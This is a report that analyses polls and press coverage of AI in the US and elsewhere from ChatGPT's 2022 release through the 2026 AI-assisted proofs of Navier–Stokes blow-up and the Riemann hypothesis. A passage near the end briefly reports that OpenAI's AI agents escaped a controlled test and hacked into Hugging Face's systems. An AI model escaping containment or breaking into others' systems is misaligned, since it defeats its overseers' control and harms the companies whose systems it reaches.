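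Researchers extracted 93,623 prompts from screenshots that ChatGPT users had posted. The largest topic was COVID-19 vaccination, followed by requests for rap lyrics, translation, role-playing games and rhymed poetry. The ten largest topics together account for only about 5% of the prompts. The software did not assign scattered prompts to any topic, which lowers that share, but it still suggests that people were mostly asking for things nobody else had thought to ask. IBM chose what the public saw Deep Blue and Watson do, whereas ChatGPT's users devised their own demonstrations, and anyone who doubted a screenshot could type in the same request.

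### An experiment nobody planned

The ideal test of whether the form of a demonstration matters would be to give the public one AI system in two forms and compare the results. Deep Blue and AlphaGo differed in game, country, decade and company, any of which might explain why people received them differently. OpenAI came closer to the ideal test by accident. It released InstructGPT and ChatGPT within a year of each other, and text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT only two days apart, so other news can't explain why ChatGPT spread around the world while text-davinci-003 drew attention only from developers. If Schulman is right that InstructGPT and ChatGPT scored about the same on standard tests, a jump in raw ability can't explain ChatGPT's wider reach either.

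The remaining explanation is the form in which OpenAI offered the model. But the price, the chat window, the training on conversations and the appeal to the general public all changed at once, so comparing the two releases cannot separate their effects. OpenAI ended GPT-3's waiting list in November 2021, which shows that permission alone was not enough. Earlier chatbots also show this. People had been able to chat with machines before but had mostly not found it worth their time. Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's developers, mentioned the "many prior attempts at a general-purpose chatbot" to Heaven as a reason for having expected little. A chat window seems to need a model good enough to hold a conversation. OpenAI could have tested this by putting InstructGPT in a free chat window in January 2022, but it did not.

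The two models were also probably not equally able from a newcomer's point of view. Standard tests use well-formed questions, but a newcomer asks a clumsy one, gets an answer and decides within a minute or two whether to go on. Conversational training helps a model respond well to such questions, and Fedus said that it had a big positive effect. Part of what looks like better packaging was therefore a real improvement that the tests did not detect.

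OpenAI's staff also had a reason to stress how little was new in ChatGPT. The company had not prepared for its release any differently from earlier ones, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, defended this to Heaven by saying that GPT-3.5 was already publicly available. The release dates and the raters' preferences support the staff's account, but both also come from OpenAI.

The original GPT-3 is a much looser comparison for ChatGPT than InstructGPT is. It came out two and a half years before ChatGPT, in the first summer of the pandemic, when the pandemic dominated the news. By late 2022 the public had also seen AI that makes things on request. More than 3 million people were already using OpenAI's image generator at the start of that November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), and rival image generators were also popular. Some of ChatGPT's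 first users had probably come to it through image generators.

ChatGPT's launch is a single case, and popularity feeds on itself. Screenshots bring in users, who post more screenshots, which journalists then write about. This can turn a small early advantage into a huge one, so the gap in tweets or users between ChatGPT and GPT-3 is a poor measure of how much better ChatGPT suited the public. A similar product released in a busier week might have grown more slowly, though it probably would not have failed altogether, given how steadily use has risen since.

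### Coverage without access

Google's LaMDA is a useful comparison because it was built for conversation, unlike GPT-3, but was not open to the public as ChatGPT later was. In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing LaMDA, had come to believe it was sentient. Lemoine published an edited transcript in which LaMDA described its feelings. Google rejected his claim and dismissed him the following month.

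The story traveled well beyond the technology press, and specialists were still discussing it months later. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in the week of ChatGPT's release. The abstract of his talk, *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2022), mentions widespread discussion of whether LaMDA 2 and GPT-3 might be sentient. By then Google had only begun to offer LaMDA in a test environment, and DeepMind had decided not to release its chatbot, Sparrow, for security reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022).

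In Miyazaki and colleagues' data, the number of people using AI hashtags and the volume of Google searches for AI both stayed level through the summer of 2022, so the LaMDA controversy evidently produced no lasting rise in general interest. This evidence is limited, because neither series would include someone who looked up "LaMDA" or "sentient", and neither measures what people believed. But it fits the fact that readers of the story could only decide whether to trust an engineer or his employer. Access to LaMDA would have let them find out that a machine could now hold a sensible conversation, which the argument about sentience pushed into the background, though it would not have settled whether LaMDA had feelings.

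People did not each need hands-on access to ChatGPT to take an interest in it, since it drew great attention in China, where it was hard to use. Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Last Week with ChatGPT*, collected 145,219 Weibo posts about it from its first five months. Ernie Bot, a rival from the Chinese search company Baidu, drew about a sixteenth as many posts per month, though it was easier to get in China. The Ernie Bot count covers fourteen months, including many after the novelty had worn off, so the true gap in interest was probably smaller. Tian and colleagues note that some Chinese users got around the restrictions and that videos of ChatGPT at work were plentiful online. Weibo users could see what thousands of strangers had got it to do, while people curious about LaMDA had little to go on except one employee's transcript and his company's denial.

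## What did ChatGPT change in public opinion, and what did it leave alone?

ChatGPT made people hear far more about AI, and within eight months of its release Americans had become more worried about AI. Their views on whether AI will do more good than harm changed much less, and there is little evidence that they came to see AI as more capable. Pollsters had asked several of the same questions before the release, which they had not done for Deep Blue, Watson or AlphaGo. But none of the surveys compared here took place in the weeks just before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, so other events could also have affected every comparison.

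### Six readings of one question

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
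| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The whole rise in concern came between the second and third surveys. Over those eight months, the share with mixed feelings fell by ten points and the excited share by five, so most of the net movement came from the mixed group. These are totals for each survey, and many individuals may have moved the other way. The excited share had already fallen by three points before December 2022, though Pew's change of wording may account for that.

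After August 2023, no column moved by more than two points, even though AI companies released much more capable models over the next three years. Part of the reason may be that the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who went from slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 to badly frightened in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

The total has held steady, but the parties have traded places, much as younger and older adults have. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to Roser, and Pew's headline on its own analysis describes Democrats as "now" the more worried party. A product release is unlikely to have caused this swap, and politics seems a better guess.

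Americans' expectations about AI and jobs kept shifting after their concern about AI had leveled off. In August 2024, 64% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 71% did, and the share expecting more jobs was 5% both times. Concern rose by one point over the same period.

### Questions from 2015

In January 2023 the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) repeated questions it had asked in April 2015. Both were telephone polls of American adults, with 1,005 respondents in 2015 and 805 in 2023.

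| Answer | April 2015 | January 26–30, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the term "artificial intelligence" | 70% | 91% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | 12% | 35% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 11% | 9% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |
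| At least somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% |

The first two rows concern attention, which rose enormously. ChatGPT can't account for all of the rise, because the eight years also brought AlphaGo, voice assistants and much else, but 60% of respondents had already heard of programs like it. The next four rows concern AI's expected effects, and none of them moved by more than two points. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Americans' overall view of AI was about the same as it had been before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

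That view dates back to at least 1987, when another firm, Cambridge Reports, asked Americans the same good-or-harm question, and 39% expected more harm, 29% equal amounts of each and 20% more good. The share expecting more harm was about 40% in 1987, 2015 and 2023, a period that included Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaGo and ChatGPT. The share expecting more good halved, but that drop had already happened by 2015. The question's wording may be out of date. It asks what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to" build computers with artificial intelligence, which was hypothetical in 1987 but no longer seemed so to people who had used ChatGPT.

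Worry about human existence, in the last row, is the exception. It rose by eleven points, more than sampling error would easily explain, and the share who were "very worried" went from 16% to 25%. People might answer this way if they had come to see AI as more powerful but thought no better or worse of its everyday effects.

But the order of the questions offers another possible explanation. In 2023 Monmouth's interviewers asked the good-or-harm question first, then brought up ChatGPT, news articles written by machines and students cheating on schoolwork, and only then asked about the threat to humanity. Several minutes of talk about ChatGPT, which did not exist at the time of the 2015 interview, could have made respondents more anxious. However, most of the questions about particular uses of AI, such as robotic nurses, also came after the ChatGPT questions, and the answers hardly differed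 from 2015. Approval of armed drones that choose their own targets fell from 40% to 34%, but approval of self-driving delivery trucks rose by six points.

### When the mood turned

A lot happened in AI during the eight months in which Pew's figure jumped. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, and a *New York Times* columnist published a conversation in which it declared its love for him. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, Google released a rival chatbot, Bard, and the open letter calling for a pause appeared. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That month Sam Altman also testified before a Senate subcommittee, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and their rival Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and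 nuclear war. Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly over AI.

Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023), an online survey of 2,200 American adults conducted on April 25–27, 2023, for the Stevens Institute of Technology, found that 38% thought the positives of greater AI adoption outweighed the negatives, down from 48% in 2021. Pew found that opinion had hardly worsened between late 2021 and mid-December 2022. If both are right, much of the ten-point fall came between December and the end of April, before Hinton left Google, the hearing took place and the statement on extinction was published.

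This inference combines polls from two firms that asked different questions, and Morning Consult did not draw a random sample. Concern may also have kept rising through the summer. Still, it counts against the idea that a few famous people frightened a contented public that May. Bing, GPT-4 and the March letter remain possible causes, as does the slow arrival of ChatGPT in schools and offices.

Miyazaki and colleagues found that the surge of interest after ChatGPT did not significantly change overall sentiment toward AI in tweets up to that spring. Only the tone of cryptocurrency tweets improved markedly, and that reflects cryptocurrency more than AI. Tweets about generative AI were mostly positive, and people in occupations more exposed to AI were more positive than others. This doesn't contradict the polls, because people who tweet about a new tool are an eager minority. But anyone who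 had relied on Twitter that spring would have missed the largest recorded shift in American attitudes to AI.

### Hearing more, worrying more, knowing no more

Americans became more concerned about AI as they heard more about it. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) compares a summer 2023 survey of 11,201 adults with one from the previous December. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%. In that group, concern rose from 31% to 47% and excitement fell from 23% to 15%. Among people who had heard a little, concern rose from 39% to 58%.

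In both surveys, people who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than those who had heard a little. If seven in every hundred Americans had simply moved from "a little" to "a lot" and adopted the December views of the group they joined, their concern would have fallen from 39% to 31%, and the national figure would have fallen by about half a point. Instead, the national figure rose by 14 points, so nearly all of the rise came from changes of mind within each group. Something in what people heard had changed, whether they heard a lot or a little.

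Most of the people who became more concerned about AI can't have done so through long experience with ChatGPT. Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) found that in the third week of March 2023, 62% of Americans had heard little or nothing about ChatGPT, and only about one in seven had used it. Concern rose most among people who had heard only a little about AI, and presumably few of them used ChatGPT regularly.

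After the summer of 2023, Americans kept hearing more about AI and using it more. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that the share who had heard a lot about AI had reached 47% by 2025, but concern was two points lower than in 2023. Familiarity and concern rose together only once, over eight months, and concern did not rise further in the next three years. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that concern grows with familiarity, or with the more hopeful theory that people lose their fear of AI once they have tried it.

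People can use a chatbot every day and still dread what chatbots will do to everyone else. In a 2026 Pew survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one, while for their own lives the figures were 31% and 23% (Good Faith Media, *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*, 2026). Marist found the same gap in March 2023, when a majority expected businesses to use AI to replace people, but most Americans working for pay did not expect AI to be doing their own job within a decade. Using a chatbot teaches people about AI's effect on their own lives, but Pew asks about "daily life" in general, which may draw more on their expectations for society.

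Self-reported knowledge of AI did not rise in Morning Consult's poll. In both 2021 and April 2023, 47% of adults said that they had heard of AI and knew a little about it. The share who had never heard of it went from 11% to 12%, and the share who thought they often interacted with AI fell two points to 34%. These results seem at odds with Pew's and Monmouth's, but the questions differ, and a person can hear a great deal about AI without feeling better informed. People may also have changed their standard for knowing "a little", since someone who chose that answer in 2021 could have learned a lot from using ChatGPT while discovering how much more there was to know.

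### Loans, prisoners and a chatbot

A Swiss survey asked about particular decisions instead of AI in general, and its results suggest that ChatGPT changed people's views of systems that have little to do with it. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put the same questions to 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and to 1,488 others in July and August 2023. A polling firm set quotas for age, sex and language region and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents judged seven decisions that an AI system might make:

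- spotting fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing whom to interview for a job
- ending a medical treatment
- releasing a prisoner

Average acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven, according to the caption of the paper's first chart (a later passage gives five). Across all seven, the answer "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. Each of the three answers in between moved by less than two points, so the change was mainly an increase in complete rejection.

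Baumann and colleagues also asked how people and machines should share these decisions. The share who wanted a human to decide without AI rose from 18% to 26%. Most people still wanted a combination, either a human who takes advice from AI or an AI that a human checks, but their share fell from 72% to 67%. Very few wanted AI to decide alone in either year.

Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI that mentioned voice assistants, self-driving cars, shopping recommendations and facial recognition, but not chatbots. Respondents were also told to think of systems already in use and their obvious successors, not the killer robots in films. None of the seven decisions involves a conversation. Software that scores loan applications worked in much the same way in 2023 as in 2022, yet people were willing to delegate less to it. If ChatGPT was the cause, it changed attitudes toward "AI"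 as a single category, which is roughly what one would expect of people who had rarely had reason to distinguish between kinds of AI.

It is uncertain whether ChatGPT caused the fall. The two surveys are 17 months apart, and Baumann and colleagues write only that the boom in generative AI, meaning programs that produce text and images, is "associated" with it. Nearly everyone in the second survey had heard of ChatGPT (only 3.6% had not) and 45% had tried it, so there is again no control group. The figures for awareness and use are probably too high for Switzerland as a whole, because they are unweighted and almost half the respondents had a university degree.

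The Swiss and American results differ on which education group changed more. In Switzerland, people with university degrees held fairly steady while people with less education became more critical, widening an existing gap. In the American poll, graduates' views worsened more. The share who saw more positives than negatives fell from 62% to 45% among people with a bachelor's degree and from 41% to 32% among those without one. One possible reason is that American graduates started out more favorable. The surveys also asked different questions, and a graduate can lose enthusiasm for AI in everyday life but still accept its use to flag fake news. In both countries, the better educated remained more favorable. Swiss women also changed more than Swiss men. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's fell only for loans.

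### Whether a humanlike machine is possible

The evidence above concerns attention and attitudes. The best direct evidence on beliefs about AI's capabilities comes from a very short survey reported in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024). It asked Americans in March 2021 and April 2023 how much they agreed with three statements about a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can: that it is possible to build, that people should build it, and that it should have the same rights as a human being.

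Agreement that such a system is possible rose significantly. Respondents in both years were weakly in favor of building it, with no significant change, while opposition to giving it rights grew stronger. A survey that asked only whether building it was a good idea would have found no significant change after ChatGPT. The stronger opposition to rights is consistent with Santoro and Monin's experiments, in which people who read about advancing AI put more weight on what sets humans apart.

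The two samples came from different sources. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) explains that Jones and Skiena used Google Surveys in 2021, but Google shut the service down in late 2022. They recruited the second sample through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Each sample had nearly 500 people. People who answer online questionnaires for money probably follow technology more closely than the average American, and may have thought a humanlike machine was possible before ChatGPT came out. The change of source and ChatGPT's release both happened between the two surveys, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Jones and Skiena planned another Prolific survey for spring 2024, which would make later comparisons sound but wouldn't fix the comparison with 2021.

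The direction of the change is still believable. Gallup's figures on driving and on financial and medical advice are consistent with it, and watching a machine write a passable essay probably gave millions of people a higher opinion of what machines can do. Nobody measured well how much their opinion rose or how long the rise lasted.

### What the newspapers printed

Newspapers wrote about AI several times as often after ChatGPT's release, and somewhat more negatively. Baumann and colleagues found that AI's share of all Swiss news articles tripled during the boom, and that members of parliament raised the subject much more often. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) counted headlines about AI in ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. They found 273 from the six months before ChatGPT and 1,409 from the six months after. The monthly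 count rose steadily from 44 in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023, whereas a chess match or a quiz show produces a single burst. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones throughout, but the positive share fell by about a quarter and the negative share rose by more than half.

Sanguinetti and Palomo distrust such counts because software has difficulty judging whether a headline about detecting breast cancer in poor women is good news. They instead built an "AI anxiety index" from nine features of each headline, such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether it does something that only people do, whether the headline refers to an uncertain future, and whether it mentions dangers such as machines escaping control. Headlines that name particular people or places scored lower, on the theory that concrete stories are less unnerving. The researchers then used a statistical method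 to combine the nine features into one score from 0 to 10. The score measures how eerie a headline makes AI seem, which is related to readers' fear but not the same.

After ChatGPT's release, the index rose 11% overall. It fell 7% in the five national newspapers but rose 61% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest regional newsrooms were less prepared for the subject.

The 61% rise is probably exaggerated, however. The four regional newspapers with separate figures rose by 16%, 19%, 50% and 59%, all less than the group they belong to. Before ChatGPT, roughly three quarters of the regional headlines came from one Spanish newspaper, *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten. Afterward only about a third did, because newspapers such as the *Manchester Evening News* published far more AI headlines, in its case 27 times as many as before. This shift would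 have raised the regional average even if no newspaper had changed its style. The nine features are also only loosely related to one another, with a reliability score of 0.587, where researchers usually want at least 0.7.

Both groups' scores began to fall in March 2023, while the number of headlines kept growing. If newspapers contributed to the rise in concern that Pew recorded by August, the amount of coverage is a more likely cause than an increasingly eerie tone. This is only a hint, because only two of the ten newspapers are American and nobody matched these headlines to their readers.

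### Where other countries started

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares answers to Pew's question from 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. In 15 of the 25 countries, the most common answer was equal concern and excitement, as it had been in the United States before ChatGPT.

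A single round of interviews can't show what changed in each place, but an earlier survey shows that countries started from different points. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at Google, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, before GPT-3 existed. It asked them to describe in their own words the feelings they associated with AI. According to the summary in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), Americans, Canadians and Australians tended to mention worry and the future, while Indians, Brazilians and Nigerians were more excited. The 1,000 South Koreans stood out for talking about how useful AI is and what it might do next.

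Three years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, the Koreans who answered were less inclined to dwell on worry than Americans, who had seen no such defeat at home. The fear that some Koreans described in 2016 could still have been real. It may have faded, or it may have been confined to people who cared about Go. But the difference suggests that a week of alarm need not cause lasting fear across a country, and that Koreans and Americans already had different expectations when ChatGPT arrived.

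Much of the apparent shift in Brazilian opinion, from excitement in 2019 to about half the population being mainly concerned in 2025, probably arose because the two surveys reached different people. Kelley and colleagues used online panels in 2019, and their Brazilian respondents were 34 years old on average and more urban than the country. Poushter and colleagues found that older people, people with less education and people who use the internet less are especially likely to be concerned. An online panel in Brazil would mostly have missed these groups.

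## Did the mathematical proofs of 2026 register with the public?

General news outlets covered both of the famous proofs that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026, but there is no sign in polls that the first one changed how Americans feel about AI. By December 5, only fifteen days had passed since the second. No poll found for this report asked about either proof by name. Pollsters asked a few questions in the same words before and after the first proof, but these measured attitudes, and a proof seems more likely to affect what people think AI can do.

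### Two problems and a program that checks proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. They apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every small piece of a fluid, accounting for the pressure on it, friction from its neighbors and any outside force such as gravity. Engineers routinely use approximate solutions, for example to predict how air flows around a wing. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, in the exact solutions, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps a finite speed, or whether its speed can "blow up," meaning grow without limit in a finite time. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the problem had stumped them for almost 200 years, and around 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution.

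On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can blow up. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The proof relies on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the terms of the prize allow. No real liquid reaches infinite speed, but the equations treat a fluid as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules, and in some extreme cases they evidently stop describing anything physical. On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, also with heavy use of AI.

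The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by one and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts how many there are up to any point. It predicts 78,628 primes below one million, 130 more than the true count of 78,498. According to the hypothesis, this error can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number, which limits it to about 550 for one million. Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis, and many had published theorems that assumed it was true, which now hold outright.

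Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and released it on November 20, the same day as the work with Buckmaster. Golden's Associated Press report, *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), describes a four-page explanation on Alpöge's website and 17 million lines of Lean.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. The author states the theorem precisely and proves it in very small steps, and a program checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. The program rejects the proof if any step in the 17 million lines is faulty. People still have to confirm that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, but that only requires reading a short statement, not the whole proof. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day. A version of only 76,000 lines followed on November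 25 and also passed an outside mathematician's computer checks.

### How the news reached people

Mathematicians argued about who deserved credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Smithsonian Magazine mentioned both the dispute and the prize money in its headline. Readers can follow a quarrel over credit without knowing any mathematics, which makes it a good news story, but they learn little from it about what AI can now do. The 2022 argument over whether Google's LaMDA was sentient had a similar effect.

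The worry about the Riemann proof was that people might not understand it. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told Golden that a result like this would traditionally appear as a formal paper, and that someone who checks a paper line by line should come away understanding the proof deeply. The computer's check gives certainty without that understanding. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, a report for National Public Radio (NPR), Brumfiel (2026) asked whether anyone will ever understand the proof.

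The press hedged in both cases. A day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Freiberger (2026) explained the result in plain language for readers of the mathematics magazine Plus, under the title *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* Smithsonian used "may have solved" in its title. A local news site in Kansas ran Golden's story with "claims" in the headline on November 22, a day after the Lean community had certified the proof. Viewers in 1997 and 2016 had no such doubts, because a chess or Go match ends with a score. The Lean check is the closest equivalent, since it gives a yes or a no, but few newspaper readers probably knew what Lean was. NPR's one-line summary of Brumfiel's report made matters worse by describing the hypothesis as "verified correct by AI." A skeptical listener could conclude that the AI had checked its own work, but the program that checks Lean proofs is ordinary software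 with no AI in it.

The story also did not involve a person losing to a machine. Golden's headline is about a man who solved a problem with AI, and Alpöge wrote warmly that "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled near that finish line." The announcement came a day after Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in what Golden calls the most valuable such offering in history. Alpöge said he had found the proof late the previous Sunday and had messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. Some readers may have taken the news as marketing, though it came too late to affect the offering price.

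Specialists got much fuller coverage. By December, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) was a weekly dispatch entirely about mathematics and AI. Its December 3 entry covers two proofs of another old conjecture, about whether some formulas are much harder to compute than others.

A spike in searches for the Riemann hypothesis would be hard to interpret, as with Go in 2016, because so few people look it up in an ordinary week.

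### Before and after September 8

Quinnipiac University's polls offer the clearest comparison because its interviewers telephone random numbers and asked several of the same questions in March and September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the March results and some figures from April 2025. The university's almost identically titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the September results.

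| Answer | April 2025 | March 19–23, 2026 | September 24–27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will do more good than harm in my day-to-day life | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion on harm or good | 18% | 11% | 13% |
| Oppose an AI data center in my community | no figure | 65% | 72% |

The second and third polls have margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so a difference of less than nearly five points between them could easily be sampling error. The small fall in the first row is well below that. Only opposition to data centers clearly changed, and a theorem about fluids seems unlikely to have caused that. The large change in the first row came before March 2026, about six months before OpenAI published its proof.

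These figures don't rule out an effect. The two polls were six months apart, and the proof could have pleased as many people as it frightened. The question is also about daily life, which a proof about fluids doesn't obviously affect.

Ipsos ran an online poll for Reuters that ended on September 20, twelve days after the announcement. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of the 1,277 respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Ipsos began asking in March. The margin of error is three points, so the rise could easily be chance if the August poll was about as large. The article relates the poll to jobs, cybersecurity, data centers and warnings from AI researchers, and doesn't mention the proof.

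Other polls from that month can't show a change because each offers only one reading. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, conducted on September 24–28 by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. In May, YouGov (2026) had found 71% saying that it was moving too fast. The difference probably comes from the pollsters' samples and wording, rather than from Americans becoming less worried over a summer of alarming news.

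CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, found people optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned that it may take jobs. Any effect of the proof on public attitudes would show up in the optimism about science. But that finding was about science in general, and the optimism could easily be older than the proof.

The most useful baseline for what the public believed about AI's abilities is a YouGov poll from the summer, before either proof. It asked Americans to compare AI's thinking ability with that of 14 people, including politicians, celebrities, Ken Jennings (whom Watson had beaten on *Jeopardy!*) and the respondents themselves. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one for whom more Americans rated AI worse than better. For everyone else, including Jennings and the respondents themselves, at least as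 many rated AI better as rated it worse. People who already hold this view may not be surprised that AI can solve a hard mathematical problem, especially one most of them had never heard of. Asking the question again would test this guess, though YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel.

### Other reasons to worry in 2026

Americans had several more immediate reasons than mathematics to worry about AI in 2026. Fear for jobs is the most plausible explanation for the rise in Quinnipiac's figures before March. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points, and the share expecting it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup, which asked about the next ten years, found a smaller rise in expected job losses, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. People are less worried about their own jobs. In March, 30% of employed Americans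 told Quinnipiac they were concerned AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

Polls differ on which age group is most pessimistic about jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll it was the youngest adults, 81% of whom expected fewer opportunities. Gallup found that pessimism among people aged 18 to 29 rose from 62% to 75% but was still below the national figure. In May, CBS News (2026) also found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses.

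Electricity bills probably explain much of the opposition to data centers. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents which of three possible reasons applied to them, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the September poll, also attributes the backlash to rising electricity prices. Opposition to data centers grew while the share of people expecting AI to harm their daily lives did not, so people can evidently come to oppose data centers without changing their minds about AI.

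The campaign for the November midterm elections is harder to assess. Candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion, and Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. The Bloomberg story describes candidates as responding to voters' misgivings, which would make the campaign an effect of concern as much as a cause. But politics does seem to have influenced who worries. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026 the figure for liberals was 61%, while conservatives were almost unchanged at 44%. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought that AI was developing too quickly. A mathematical proof gives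 liberals no obvious reason to be more alarmed than conservatives. (Neither does a chatbot, which is a reason to suspect that some of these answers express views about the president who is promoting AI.)

Worry about AI didn't necessarily make it an important issue for voters. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from May 29 to June 3, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

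Americans were using AI more, but those who did not use it were the most hostile to it. According to Quinnipiac University, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and the share who said they had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. In a March poll, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen it used but had never used it themselves. If new products caused the concern, they must have done so largely through what people saw and heard of them, because those who had tried AI were less negative. However, people who dislike AI may avoid using it.

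Warnings about AI safety are the biggest obstacle to detecting an effect of the Navier–Stokes proof on public opinion, because they came at the same time. OpenAI had said that its AI agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and AI companies called for slower development. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed the news of those calls. Quinnipiac began its September release by mentioning the warnings about rogue agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also presented its findings in the context of a week of warnings. The warnings therefore seem a far more likely cause of any September rise in concern than the proof. Even so, answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good barely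 changed.

Polls show public concern about familiar dangers from AI, but the pollsters wrote the options. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten respondents said the government should give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Neither poll offered the answer that a machine had solved a problem no mathematician could. An open question about what had changed people's minds would be a fairer test of whether the proofs registered.

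### Fifteen days after the Riemann proof

The only poll found from after November 20 is a single YouGov question, *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), dated the day after Alpöge's announcement. YouGov asked whether AI will be able to solve math problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The question is unusually relevant because it measures beliefs about AI's capabilities, but it doesn't mention the proof and treats as a future possibility something that had already happened. A single poll can't distinguish people who said yes because they had heard about the Riemann hypothesis that morning from people who had assumed for years that computers are better at mathematics.

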